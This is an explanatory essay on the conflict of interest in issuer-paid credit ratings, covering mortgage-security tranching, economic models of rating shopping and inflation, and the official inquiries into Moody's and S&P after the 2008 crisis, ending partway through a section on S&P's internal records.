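# Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings and the Conflict of Interest When the Evaluated Party Chooses Its Evaluator

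## What credit ratings are and how issuers came to pay for them

A credit rating is an opinion, written as a letter grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Three companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. Since the 1970s, the borrower has usually chosen which agency rates its debt and paid for the rating, an arrangement called issuer-pays. This creates a conflict of interest because the rating is meant to inform the buyer of the debt, but the agency's income comes from the seller. The conflict became a public issue in 2007 and 2008, when securities made from American home loans, most of them with the highest rating available, lost so much value that they helped cause a world financial crisis. Companies in other fields also pay the firms that assess them. Businesses pay their own auditors, and more recently AI developers have paid outside organizations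 to test their systems.

### Bonds, defaults and letter grades

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The issuer, which may be a company, a city or a legal shell set up for the purpose, sells the bond for cash and promises to pay interest on fixed dates and to return the principal at the end. An issuer that misses a promised payment is in default. Investors demand more interest from an issuer they think might default, so a better credit rating saves the issuer money for as long as the bond lasts.

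Credit ratings run from AAA (Moody's writes Aaa) down through AA, A, BBB and BB to D, with finer steps, called notches, in between. Bonds rated BBB- or above are "investment grade", and anything lower is speculative, or junk. S&P and Fitch grade the probability of default, while Moody's grades the expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the share of their money investors would lose in a default. If a bond has a 2 percent chance of default and investors would get half their money back, its expected loss is 1 percent.

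*Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, reproduces Moody's benchmarks for expected loss. Over five years, a bond rated Aaa, the top grade, should have an expected loss below 0.0016 percent, or $16 per $1 million. For Baa1, three notches above junk, the limit is $6,050, nearly four hundred times as much.

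### From selling to investors to charging issuers

John Moody published the first securities ratings in 1909, in a book on American railroad bonds. Poor's, Standard Statistics and Fitch followed between 1916 and 1924. For about sixty years, these firms made most of their money by selling manuals to investors, and they did not charge the companies they rated. Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. Economists later used this four-year gap to measure how charging issuers affected ratings.

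Why the agencies began charging issuers when they did is still debated. One explanation is that once photocopying became cheap, a single subscriber could supply a whole trading floor with ratings, which are only a few letters long. The agencies therefore had to find customers who could not get the product free. The timing fits only loosely, since office copiers had been spreading through the 1960s. Another explanation is the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in June 1970, which left holders of its short-term notes unpaid. Investors who had taken large borrowers on trust became nervous, which gave sound borrowers a reason to pay for a rating that showed they were creditworthy.

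The remaining explanation is regulation. In 1931 the federal supervisor of national banks ruled that a bank could carry a publicly traded bond at its book value only if the bond was rated BBB or better. Insurance regulators tied capital requirements to ratings in 1951. Rules like these made ratings directly valuable to issuers, because unrated bonds were harder to sell to banks and insurers. The largest step came in 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, used ratings to set how much capital brokerage firms had to hold. Both rating agencies had already started charging issuers by then, so the 1975 rule helps explain why the arrangement lasted more than why it began.

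The SEC worried that its rule would make brokers want high ratings on the bonds they held, and that an agency might oblige them. As the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts, the SEC therefore recognized ratings only from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", or NRSRO, a status it first gave to Moody's, S&P and Fitch. The designation kept unknown firms out but did not restrict who could pay the recognized agencies.

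Later rules increased the demand for ratings. Money market funds had to keep to highly rated short-term securities. From 1989, pension funds could buy asset-backed securities, including mortgage bonds, if they were rated A or better. Under a 2001 rule, banks had to hold five times as much capital against a BBB mortgage security as against one rated AAA or AA, and ten times as much against a BB security. A high rating lowered a bank's capital requirement whether or not the bond deserved it, so some buyers had their own reasons to welcome generous ratings. This weakens the idea that investors would always discipline an agency that rated too generously.

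Disappointed investors also could not easily sue the agencies. Securities rules exempted the recognized agencies from liability for misstatements in registration documents, and courts accepted the agencies' position that ratings are opinions. In 1999, one judge ruled that an investor's reliance on ratings was "not reasonable", though regulators were relying on the same ratings.

### How a pool of risky loans becomes AAA bonds

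An agency rating a railroad judges a business that already exists, but sellers of mortgage securities in the 2000s could redesign a security until it qualified for the rating they wanted.

A mortgage-backed security begins with a pool of home loans, usually thousands of them, which a bank transfers to a trust. The trust pays for the loans by selling bonds and uses the homeowners' monthly payments to pay the bondholders. The bonds are divided into classes called tranches, and the trust pays the senior tranche first. Losses fall on the lowest tranche until it is wiped out, then on the one above it.

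The table shows who loses how much if 10, 40 or 60 percent of the loans in a $100 million mortgage pool default. The pool is divided in the proportions that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gives for a typical deal. The example assumes that when a homeowner defaults, the trust sells the house and recovers half the loan.

| Tranche | Size | Loss if 10% default | Loss if 40% default | Loss if 60% default |
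|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA (senior) | $80m | 0 | 0 | $10m |
| AA and A | $15m | 0 | $15m | $15m |
| BBB | $3m | $3m | $3m | $3m |
| BB and unrated "equity" | $2m | $2m | $2m | $2m |
| Whole pool | $100m | $5m | $20m | $30m |

The senior investors can be repaid in full even when defaults wipe out everyone below them, because the $20 million underneath them absorbs losses first. This protection is called subordination. It means that most of a pool of risky loans can deserve a high rating, provided the forecast of losses is right. Real deals had further protection, mainly because homeowners paid more interest than the trust owed.

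Tranching redistributes losses among investors without reducing them, and how well it protects the senior investors depends on whether the loans fail together. The commission's staff illustrate this with two $1 bonds, each with an even chance of paying nothing, and two $1 claims on the proceeds, with the senior claim paid first. If the bonds fail independently, the senior claim goes unpaid only when both fail, which happens 25 percent of the time. If they always fail together, it goes unpaid 50 percent of the time and is no safer than a single bond. The relative gap widens as the bonds get safer. If each bond has a 10 percent chance of default, the senior claim fails 1 percent of the time when defaults are independent and 10 percent when the bonds always fail together.

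A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, repeats this process with lower-rated tranches. Suppose a bank collects the $3 million BBB tranche from each of 100 deals like the one above, puts all $300 million into a new trust and cuts that into tranches. In the commission's typical example, 76 percent of such a CDO is rated AAA, so BBB tranches now back $228 million of AAA bonds. This is reasonable if the 100 pools' losses are independent, because 24 of the BBB tranches could fail completely before the CDO's AAA investors lost anything. But each BBB tranche starts to lose money when its pool has lost 2 percent, and is wiped out at 5 percent. If house prices fell across the whole country and every pool lost 5 percent, all 100 tranches would be worthless, and so would the CDO's AAA bonds, even though the AAA bonds of the original mortgage deals would have lost nothing.

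According to the SEC's *Proposed Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2008), the agencies usually modeled a CDO mainly from the ratings of the bonds inside it, without going back to the underlying loans, so a mistake in the bonds' ratings carried over into the CDO's rating.

### How a mortgage deal got its rating

The arranger, the party that put a deal together, was usually an investment bank. It first sent an agency data on every loan in the pool, along with a proposed set of tranches and the protection against losses planned for each. An agency analyst ran the loans through a model that used 40 to 60 characteristics of each loan, such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. The model estimated losses under stresses of varying severity, and a tranche needed enough protection to withstand the harshest of these to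 be rated AAA.

In an example from the SEC, the harshest scenario has 40 percent of a pool's loans defaulting, and half of the defaulted amount is recovered. The pool loses 20 percent, so a tranche needs 20 percent of the deal beneath it to be rated AAA. If the arranger has proposed only 18 percent, the analyst might conclude that the top tranche is only AA, or might decide that a good loan servicer or the record of similar pools makes 18 percent enough. The rules allowed either conclusion, and on a $100 million pool the choice determined whether $82 million or $80 million could be sold as AAA. Arrangers wanted the senior tranche to be as large as possible because it paid the lowest interest.

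The analyst normally told the arranger the preliminary grade in private, a preview known as a shadow rating. If it was below AAA, the arranger could accept it, or could get AAA by moving 2 percent of the deal into a lower tranche or swapping some of the mortgages. After checks on cash flow and legal documents, a committee at the agency voted on the grades and told the arranger before the public. Most arrangers could appeal. This process is not improper on its face, since a structure that adds protection deserves a better grade, but it also gave the arranger a chance to argue for a more lenient assumption instead of adding protection.

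A bank putting together a CDO often knew what rating it was likely to get before it asked for one. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, report that the people designing these deals had free access to the agencies' rating software. A bank would send its outline to one or more agencies, and the two sides might then go back and forth over the assumptions. The outcome mattered because CDO prospectuses typically made specified ratings a condition of the sale. The offering document for Independence III, for example, required its top notes to be rated AAA by S&P and Aaa by Moody's. If the bank and agency could not agree, Griffin and Tang write, the bank could pay a small contract-breaking fee and potentially use another agency's ratings.

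The SEC found that a rating agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating, though it sometimes got a breakup fee for work already done. An agency that insisted on 20 percent when a rival would accept 18 could therefore do all the analysis and lose most of the fee.

A rating agency could also lose more than one deal, because it had few customers. SEC staff examined 642 deals backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit or limited proof of income. They found that 22 arrangers had underwritten the deals and that 12 of those arrangers accounted for 80 percent of them, by both number and dollar value. A bank that brings dozens of mortgage deals a year has a good deal more influence over Moody's than a company that sells one bond every few years.

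Between 2000 and 2007, by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's count, Moody's and S&P each went from rating between half and 70 percent of new mortgage securities to rating over 90 percent, while Fitch fell to around 40 percent. (The shares add up to more than 100 percent because most deals carried two or three ratings.) Moody's share of CDOs dropped from over 90 percent to between 60 and 70 percent during 2003 and 2004, and was back above 90 percent by the third quarter of 2005. An agency could therefore lose business quickly, though these figures don't establish why it did.

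Moody's had a financial incentive to keep this business. Its revenue from rating mortgage securities, CDOs and similar products rose from about $200 million in 2000 to nearly $900 million in 2006, when it made up more than two-fifths of the company's total revenue.

### The collapse

Most of what the agencies rated in those years got the top grade. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, examined 3,144 deals from 2001 to 2007, covering 12.1 million loans. On average, AAA securities made up 82.4 percent of the value of a subprime deal and 93.1 percent of an Alt-A deal, which was built on loans to borrowers with better credit but often little paperwork. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities of all kinds between 2000 and 2007 and gave Aaa to 90 percent of them by value. It also rated $736 billion of CDOs built from such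 securities and gave Aaa to 84 percent by value.

House prices began to fall nationally in 2006, and by early 2009 they were down 31 percent. The first mass downgrade came on July 10, 2007, when S&P put 612 subprime tranches on watch in the morning and Moody's cut 399 in the afternoon, nearly all of them from the lower grades. After that day, Moody's rated another $119 billion of new mortgage securities, 90 percent of it Aaa. By February 2008 it had downgraded at least one tranche in 94.2 percent of the subprime deals it had rated in 2006. These downgrades averaged six notches on deals backed by first mortgages and nearly ten on those backed by second mortgages, compared with a notch or two for a corporate bond downgraded in an ordinary year.

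The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission counted $2.5 trillion of mortgage securities and $564 billion of CDOs downgraded between January 2007 and the spring of 2010. A downgrade is only a change of opinion, and actual losses were more uneven. Of the mortgage securities that Moody's had rated Aaa in 2006, about 80 percent were downgraded, but just under 10 percent had failed to make a promised payment of principal. Among that year's Aaa CDO bonds, over 80 percent failed to pay. Much of the difference arose because many CDOs were built from Baa mortgage tranches, which were thin and so easily wiped out. More than 80 percent of the Baa mortgage tranches had also failed to pay.

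Ashcraft and colleagues describe the two competing explanations for these downgrades as of 2010. Critics blamed the incentives of the issuer-pays model, or a lack of diligence or competence. The agencies replied that the fall in house prices had surprised almost everyone in the market, and that they had been asking for more protection on subprime deals as the loans got riskier. Downgrade totals cannot show which explanation is right, because an honest agency with a bad housing forecast could have given the same AAA ratings as an agency that forecast well but yielded to issuers.

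## Economic models of bias when the seller chooses the rater

An issuer's power to choose its rating agency can raise published ratings in two ways. In rating shopping, the issuer collects several opinions and publishes only the favorable ones, so published ratings can be biased even if every opinion is honest. In rating catering, an agency gives a higher grade than its own evidence supports to win or keep the issuer's business. Economists have modeled both, partly because a rule that stops one can fail to stop the other.

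### Shopping among honest raters

Suppose a bond's true quality is 70 on a scale of 100. Several agencies score it, and each score equals the true quality plus an error that averages zero. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, so about two-thirds of the scores fall within s points of the true quality. A score picked at random would be right on average, but the issuer publishes only the highest, so the published score is too high on average.

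The higher of two scores exceeds their average by half the gap between them. If the errors are independent, the gap averages 1.13s, so the published score is too high by 0.56s on average (exactly, s/√π), even though nobody has lied. With three agencies, the bias is 0.85s. If s is 8 points, the issuer of our 70-point bond can expect to publish a score of 74.5 after asking two agencies and 76.8 after asking three.

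In practice the errors will not be independent, because the agencies study the same loans with similar models. Each error has a part shared by all the agencies and a part specific to one agency. The shared part moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect which agency the issuer chooses. If the errors have correlation r, the specific part has a standard deviation of s√(1−r), so the shopping bias is multiplied by √(1−r), which halves it when r is 0.75.

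| Opinions sought | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| 3 | 76.8 | 73.4 |
| 5 | 79.3 | 74.7 |

Investors are still exposed to the error that agencies share. At a correlation of 0.75, this error has a standard deviation of 6.9 points, three times the bias from shopping between two agencies. If every agency wrongly expects house prices to keep rising, all their ratings will be too generous, and investors can lose heavily even with hardly any shopping. Changing who picks the agency would not prevent this kind of honest error.

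In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model a bond market with honest raters. The issuer can buy up to two private previews of ratings and decide which to publish before investors bid. Hiding a low rating makes the bond look better, but publishing it reduces investors' uncertainty, which raises the price they will pay. An issuer with scores of 75 and 73 might well publish both, while one with 78 and 62 would be tempted to publish only the 78.

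The gain from shopping therefore depends on how much the agencies disagree, and Skreta and Veldkamp define a complex asset as one whose ratings contain more noise, meaning a larger s. If s is 2 points for a plain corporate bond, the higher of two ratings is 1.1 points too high. For a CDO with an s of 8, it is 4.5 points too high. This could explain why issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s without much complaint about bias. Issuers kept paying for ratings as the market moved toward assets that are harder to rate. According to figures Skreta and Veldkamp cite, sales of CDOs backed by structured products grew from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

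An issuer has no reason to pay for a rating so noisy that investors mostly ignore it. In Skreta and Veldkamp's numerical example, bias therefore rises with an asset's complexity until issuers stop buying ratings, and then disappears. The typical issuer seeks one preview for a simple asset, two for a moderately complex one, one again as complexity increases further, and finally none.

Ratings shopping can also change what issuers choose to sell. An issuer that must publish every rating prefers a simple asset, because complex assets get noisier ratings, which leave investors uncertain and lower the price. If the issuer can hide ratings, noise gives it a wider range of scores to pick from, so it may design an asset that is harder to rate.

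Adding more agencies makes ratings shopping worse, or at best leaves it unchanged, because each one gives the issuer another chance at a rating that happens to be high. Competition may also make previews cheaper, which encourages issuers to ask for more of them. Griffin and Tang described how CDO bankers had free access to the agencies' rating software, which must have brought the cost of a rough preview close to zero.

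### When an agency gains by inflating

Catering can be modeled only if the agency has a decision to make. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, start with a bond that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good bond never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability p. The agency's analysis correctly identifies the bond's type with probability e, its precision, which is between one half (a coin toss) and one. The agency shows the issuer a proposed rating, and the issuer pays the fee, f, only if it decides to publish the rating. Issuers don't pay to publish bad ratings, so the agency earns nothing from a bond it rates as bad.

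Reputation restrains the agency. Let R be the present value of the profits it expects from future deals. If a highly rated bond defaults, investors discover whether the agency had seen the problem. If it had, they ignore its ratings from then on, and the agency loses R.

Now suppose the analysis points to a bad bond. An honest report earns no fee and keeps R safe, while a false "good" earns f and puts R at risk. The bond really is bad with probability e, and a bad bond defaults with probability p, so the agency loses R with probability e × p. Inflating the rating pays when

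f > e × p × R

If precision is 90 percent and bad bonds default 20 percent of the time, the chance of exposure is 18 percent. The agency will then lie for a fee of $1,500 if its future profits are worth less than about $8,300.

The fee an issuer will pay for an inflated rating depends on how many investors are trusting. Trusting investors take the rating at face value, while sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and work out when it is rating everything good. Suppose 1,000 investors would each buy one unit of an unrated bond, at a price that leaves the issuer $10.50 a unit after investors get their required return. A trusting investor who sees a good rating buys two units but needs a better return to take the second, so the issuer makes $7.50 on each, or $15 in all. Sophisticated investors won't buy at that price. If 800 investors are trusting, the inflated rating brings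 in $12,000 instead of $10,500, and the issuer will pay up to $1,500 for it. If 900 are trusting, the issuer will pay up to $3,000, and the future profits needed to keep the agency honest double to about $16,700.

In general, let t be the trusting share of investors, G the issuer's proceeds per unit when investors believe the bond is good, and N its proceeds per unit without a rating. Measuring R per investor in the market, a lone agency inflates when

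2tG − N > e × p × R

Under the model's assumptions about required returns, the left side is positive only if more than half of investors are trusting. That share is easier to believe because trusting investors need not be gullible. Bolton and colleagues include pension fund managers whose pay barely depends on how their bonds perform, and note that rules requiring good ratings can give managers the same attitude.

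Greater precision makes a good rating more valuable to trusting investors, which raises the fee, but it also makes a false rating more likely to be exposed. The effect of detection is clearer. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, an assumption they call somewhat extreme. A real agency can blame bad luck or a bad model. If investors could recognize only one lie in four, R would have to be four times as large to have the same effect.

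A boom changes both sides of the inequality. Investors have less reason to check ratings when few bonds are failing, so more of them trust the ratings and the fee rises. Defaults are also rarer, which lowers the chance of exposure. If p fell from 20 to 10 percent in the example and the fee stayed at $3,000, only an agency with more than $33,000 of future profits at stake would remain honest. The risk of inflated ratings is especially high at the end of a boom. In a two-period version of the model, the agency inflates in the first period whenever it gives the second period's profits less weight than the first's, as it would if it expected to lose most of its business.

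Bolton and colleagues find that adding a second agency makes the market less efficient even if both agencies are honest, although two opinions contain more information than one. Suppose each agency is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent. A lone agency gives a bad bond a good rating 10 percent of the time, but at least one of two agencies does so 19 percent of the time. When the two disagree, an investor who saw both ratings would know no more than before seeing either. But the issuer publishes only the good one and sets a price that only trusting investors will pay. They buy too much, and sophisticated investors, who would have gained from buying a little at a lower price, buy nothing.

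Competition can sometimes result in two honest agencies, which is still better than one that inflates its ratings. A second good rating adds less to a bond's price than the first, so neither agency can charge much for an inflated one. But competitors also split future profits, so each has less to lose from a scandal. Jeon and Lovo (2013) survey the theories in *Credit Rating Industry* and conclude that it is unclear from the models whether more competition among agencies is good for society.

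Bolton and colleagues also let the issuer respond to a bad preview by restructuring the bond. The issuer keeps a junior tranche and moves just enough risk into it for the senior tranche to earn a good rating. The agency tells the truth about the senior tranche, but investors who pay for a typical good bond get one that only just qualifies. They conclude that such tranching serves only to deceive trusting investors. That claim is too strong for real markets, because every investor in the model is indifferent to risk and so lacks the ordinary reason for buying a safer slice.

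### Whether reputation is enough

The agencies answered the charge of catering by saying that their reputations were worth more than any fee. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines this defense in a model of one agency that rates bonds repeatedly. Investors don't know whether the agency is committed to honesty or is honest only when honesty is profitable. A record of accurate ratings raises their confidence, which lets the agency charge more for a high rating. Jeon and Lovo explain that when these ratings are a major source of income, an opportunistic agency becomes lax once its reputation is strong enough. The agency can then cycle between earning trust through accurate ratings and using that trust to sell inflated ones. A strong reputation is therefore weak evidence of present honesty, since an inflated rating is worth most when people believe it. Moody's reliance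 on mortgage securities and CDOs by 2006 was the kind of dependence that leads to lax ratings in the model.

Cole and Cooley (2014) disagree in *Rating Agencies*, where they present a model in which reputation keeps ratings sound in equilibrium even though issuers pay. Theory alone can't settle this, because the answer depends on how much business an agency would lose after a scandal. Jeon and Lovo note that the big agencies remained very powerful after the crisis ruined their reputations, which suggests that the loss was smaller than the agencies' defense implied. Regulations that required ratings gave issuers a reason to keep buying them.

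Several other models describe agencies that care about reputation and still give unreliable ratings. Jeon and Lovo cite work by Frenkel in which an agency has one reputation among investors and another among issuers. Issuers know the quality of their own bonds, so they can spot a lenient agency before investors do, and the agency can attract their business with a reputation for leniency. In Fulghieri, Strobl and Xia (2012), an agency publishes harsh ratings of issuers that never asked for one. These ratings punish issuers that refuse to pay, which lets the agency charge higher fees, and they make the agency look tough to investors.

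Concern for reputation can distort ratings even if nobody wants them inflated. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings?* argues that concern for reputation is not the same as concern for reliability. Jeon and Lovo describe a model by Mariano in which an agency wants to look well informed but doubts its own private evidence. If nearly everyone expects a bond to be repaid, the agency's safest choice is to agree, even if its analysts have found something worrying. Changing who pays the agency would not remove this incentive.

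### Can buyers correct for the bias?

The main objection to all these models is that investors know issuers pay for ratings, so they should discount them. If they did, issuers would gain nothing from inflated ratings.

The objection is correct for simple shopping if investors know enough. For the bond with a true quality of 70 and independent rating errors of 8 points, an investor who knows that the published score is the better of two can subtract 4.5 points. The corrected score has a typical error of 6.6 points, which is lower than the 8 points for a single honest rating but higher than the 5.7 points for the average of both. So shopping does little damage when investors know how much of it took place.

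But to correct for the bias, investors have to know how many opinions the issuer sought and how much the agencies' scores vary for that kind of bond. An investor who thinks the standard deviation is 4 points when it is really 8 will subtract 2.3 and still overpay. Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors make no correction. They defend this assumption by noting that the historical record came mostly from simple bonds, for which ratings had been close to unbiased. Even a rational investor would have needed a long run of results from complex securities to notice that ratings had become more biased.

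Skreta and Veldkamp concede that ratings shopping would fail if investors were fully informed. If investors know that an issuer holds two ratings and has published only one, they will assume the hidden rating is terrible, so an issuer whose hidden rating is mediocre does better to publish it. The next-worst issuers then have the same reason to publish, and so on until almost nothing stays hidden. Investors may have become suspicious in this way because of the crisis, and Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that shopping might then stop benefiting issuers even without new regulation.

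The process breaks down if investors can't tell whether a hidden rating exists. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017) study issuers that can request ratings without disclosing the request. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh summarize the result from an earlier version of this work in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (2013). Investors who see one good rating cannot tell whether the issuer sought only one or is hiding a worse one. Knowing this, they discount the rating, so prices are right on average even though published ratings are biased. However, issuers buy too many ratings. To see why, suppose that half of all single ratings are the better of two, with the numbers used above. A sensible investor then subtracts 2.3 points from every single rating, including those of issuers that asked only once. An honest issuer is therefore penalized for other issuers' shopping unless it shops too.

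Catering is harder to correct for than shopping. If an agency calls every bond good, investors can ignore its ratings, but they cannot recover what the agency knew about which bonds are good. Inflated ratings can also do harm when they still contain some information and investors discount them accurately. *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* (Goldstein and Huang, 2020) models creditors who know that the agency inflates ratings and respond rationally. The agency can still make the economy less efficient, because more firms get high ratings and some of them use the credit to take desperate gambles.

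Investors who know a rating is inflated may still act as if they believed it. Pagano and Volpin (2010), in *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options*, point out that ratings inflation benefits issuers even when investors are fully rational, if regulations force investors to buy highly rated bonds and such bonds are scarce. The same is true if portfolio managers have an incentive to take too much risk. Under the 2001 US capital rule, a bank that privately judged a AAA mortgage security to be of BBB quality still got the lower capital requirement, so it had reason to value the rating more for the capital relief than for the information.

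Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) build a model around this kind of regulatory relief. By Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's account, all the investors in it have rational expectations, and the agency decides how much effort to put into research. When regulation favors highly rated bonds, the agency gives more firms high ratings, and the ratings may become more or less informative. Josephson and Shapiro (2015), in *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance*, reach a related result for an agency that both designs and rates securities. Some investors in their model may buy only securities whose ratings meet a minimum quality requirement, and raising that minimum increases ratings inflation.

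### Changing the fee or the payer

In the catering model, the agency inflates ratings because it gets its fee only if the issuer likes the rating. If the issuer instead pays up front regardless of the rating, the agency loses that incentive and does best by protecting its reputation. New York's attorney general and the three big agencies adopted a version of this in 2008. But the issuer can still pay two agencies and publish only the better rating. Bolton and colleagues therefore recommend combining upfront fees with compulsory publication of every rating the issuer requests. In their model, this combination makes the best use of the information the agencies have.

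In the model in Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's 2009 draft, compulsory publication has an unintended effect. A second rating is less valuable to an issuer that can no longer hide a bad result, so the issuer buys only one. Investors are still better off than when issuers buy two ratings and can shop.

A disclosure rule is also easy to evade. Skreta and Veldkamp observe that informal advice is hard to distinguish from a rating, and that an issuer can alter a bond slightly after a bad preview so that the preview no longer applies. Upfront fees have a similar weakness. Pagano and Volpin warn that issuers can compare the agencies' models and keep returning to whichever agency gives the best ratings. An agency paid upfront has no reason to inflate a bond's rating to earn the fee for that bond, but it still has a reason to be lenient in general.

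Upfront payment creates a further problem, because an agency that already has its money can skimp on the work. Bolton and colleagues show that if good analysis is costly and nobody can check it, the ratings of an agency paid in advance would be no more accurate than a coin toss. Issuers would foresee this and not hire the agency. They conclude that upfront fees require outside supervision of the agencies' methods.

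Kashyap and Kovrijnykh focus on this hidden effort. Their model leaves out ratings shopping, and in its basic version the agency cannot lie, so any errors come from too little research. The best contract pays according to results and never pays for a high rating followed by failure. It pays for either a high rating followed by success or a low rating, depending on how likely people thought the project was to be good. If good projects succeed 80 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent, the contract should reward low ratings when fewer than a third of projects are good, and high ratings followed by success otherwise. A flat upfront fee can provide the same incentives only if the agency's record determines what it can charge next time. Competition weakens these incentives by lowering fees, which leads agencies to do less research.

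Skreta and Veldkamp argue that charging investors instead of issuers would end ratings shopping, because investors risking their own money want the most accurate information. Even an investor who needs an inflated rating to satisfy a regulator would use all the available evidence to decide how much to bid. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh likewise find that ratings contain larger errors when the issuer orders them than when investors do. The issuer wants some accuracy, but paying for more of it cuts into its profit.

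The case against the investor-pays model is that investors may buy too little information, or none. A rating costs a lot to produce and almost nothing to copy. Even if nobody copies it, subscribers reveal what they know by bidding less for bonds they distrust, which lowers the price. Other investors can learn from the price without paying, and they learn more when there are more subscribers.

The market for ratings paid for by investors can also collapse completely. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, competition drives the price of a rating down to its production cost divided by the number of buyers. Suppose the research costs $100,000 and is worth $5,000 to each investor. Fifty subscribers would each pay $2,000 and benefit, but ten would each face a price of $10,000 and cancel. If nobody has subscribed yet, the first investor would face the whole $100,000, so nobody subscribes, although everyone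 would gain if 50 of them did so together. An issuer would often be willing to pay for the rating in this situation, and a biased rating can be more useful than no rating.

How serious this danger is depends on who buys the bonds. An insurance company with a billion dollars at stake may find the $100,000 worth paying even if it is the only subscriber. Since institutions bought most complex securities, Skreta and Veldkamp think the problem may be manageable in that market. Pagano and Volpin go further and prefer investor-pays to other reforms, provided that regulators rely less on ratings and issuers release full data on the loans behind each security. They would also bar issuers from paying agencies indirectly through consulting fees. Bolton and colleagues' 2009 draft considers a tax on bond trades to prevent free riding. The tax could work as well as upfront fees with compulsory publication,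 but the government would have to set it at the right level, monitor the agencies and decide how many to support.

In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, investors can also order ratings even when the research costs more than it adds to the value of the decision. When issuers order the ratings instead, they order fewer, and the agency puts less work into each. Either arrangement can be better for society, depending on how promising the projects looked before anyone rated them.

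## What investigators found in the agencies' own records

Economic models can show when an agency would gain by inflating a rating, but not whether any agency did. To find out, US investigators spent much of the decade after the collapse reading the agencies' emails, memos and committee minutes, and questioning their staff. They found managers who weighed lost business when setting rating standards, but much less evidence that anyone knowingly gave a false rating.

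### The official inquiries

In the first investigation, about 40 SEC staff read hundreds of thousands of pages of internal records and emails at Moody's, S&P and Fitch, partly to find out whether the agencies had departed from their stated methods to publish higher ratings. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, reported in his *Statement at News Conference Announcing Release of Examination Report* (2008) that the agencies had sometimes departed from their own models, had not always disclosed it, and had not always managed conflicts of interest properly. He mainly blamed the workload, saying that short-staffed agencies cut corners as deals multiplied and became more complex. That does not fully excuse the agencies, since Moody's revenue from rating such deals more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2006, and it could have afforded more analysts.

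The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission studied the whole crisis and used Moody's as its example of a rating agency. It reviewed millions of pages of documents and interviewed more than 700 witnesses. In its final report, published in January 2011, the commission said the collapse of the housing bubble triggered the crisis and called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". It attributed Moody's failures to flawed models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, the pursuit of market share, too few resources and weak public oversight. Four of the ten commissioners dissented.

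The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations spent more than a year investigating Moody's and S&P. It subpoenaed hundreds of thousands of documents from the two companies and collected others from banks that had bought ratings. The subcommittee's senior Democrat and senior Republican both backed its April 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The report listed much the same causes as the commission had, and added that accurate ratings ran against the agencies' short-term financial interest.

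The Justice Department sued S&P in February 2013 and settled two years later for $1.375 billion. Half was a federal penalty, and the rest went to 19 states and the District of Columbia. S&P also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in revenge for S&P's 2011 downgrade of US government debt. Moody's settled in January 2017 for nearly $864 million, including a federal penalty of $437.5 million.

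Neither case went to trial, but each company acknowledged a detailed statement of facts. These statements are stronger evidence than the emails released at hearings, because the companies' lawyers could contest every line. Neither company admitted fraud in them. PBS reported that S&P's parent company stressed that its settlement contained "no findings of violations of law", and Moody's made the same point about its own, according to JD Supra's *Moody's Settles RMBS, CDO Ratings Claims*. Government officials described the S&P settlement more strongly than its text supports. One said that S&P had let the pursuit of profits bias its ratings. The agreed facts describe commercial influence on a rating model and on the timing of downgrades, but they do not identify a rating that S&P believed was false when it issued it.

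### Standards that changed when deals were at stake

The clearest example at S&P concerns CDO Evaluator, the model it used to rate CDOs. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Facts*, the head of S&P's CDO group set commercial goals for an update to the model in 2004. He wanted the update to have little effect on CDOs of lower-rated assets, where stricter results could cost S&P business. He also wanted investment-grade deals to rate two or three notches better, to win market share in synthetic CDOs, which are built from contracts that pay out according to how other debts perform. He pushed back when a senior analyst proposed changes that threatened market share.

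In July 2005, S&P showed banks a new version of a rating model before releasing it. One bank replied that the existing version gave better ratings than Moody's or Fitch on certain pools of low-rated assets, and that S&P would lose this advantage with the new one. Within two days, a manager reported that S&P had "toned down and slowed down" the release. This shows that a client's commercial objection delayed a change to the model, but not that the new version was more accurate.

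S&P's mortgage model had a similar history. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' collection of exhibits for its hearing on the agencies, includes a March 2005 S&P email in which the writer complained that a new version could have come out months earlier if staff hadn't had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". Tests had already shown that the lower tranches needed more protection. In May 2006, S&P received a warning that a change in its criteria could leave its ratings five notches behind Moody's and "kill your resi biz", meaning its business in home-loan securities. Economic models of catering are based on this threat of lost business.

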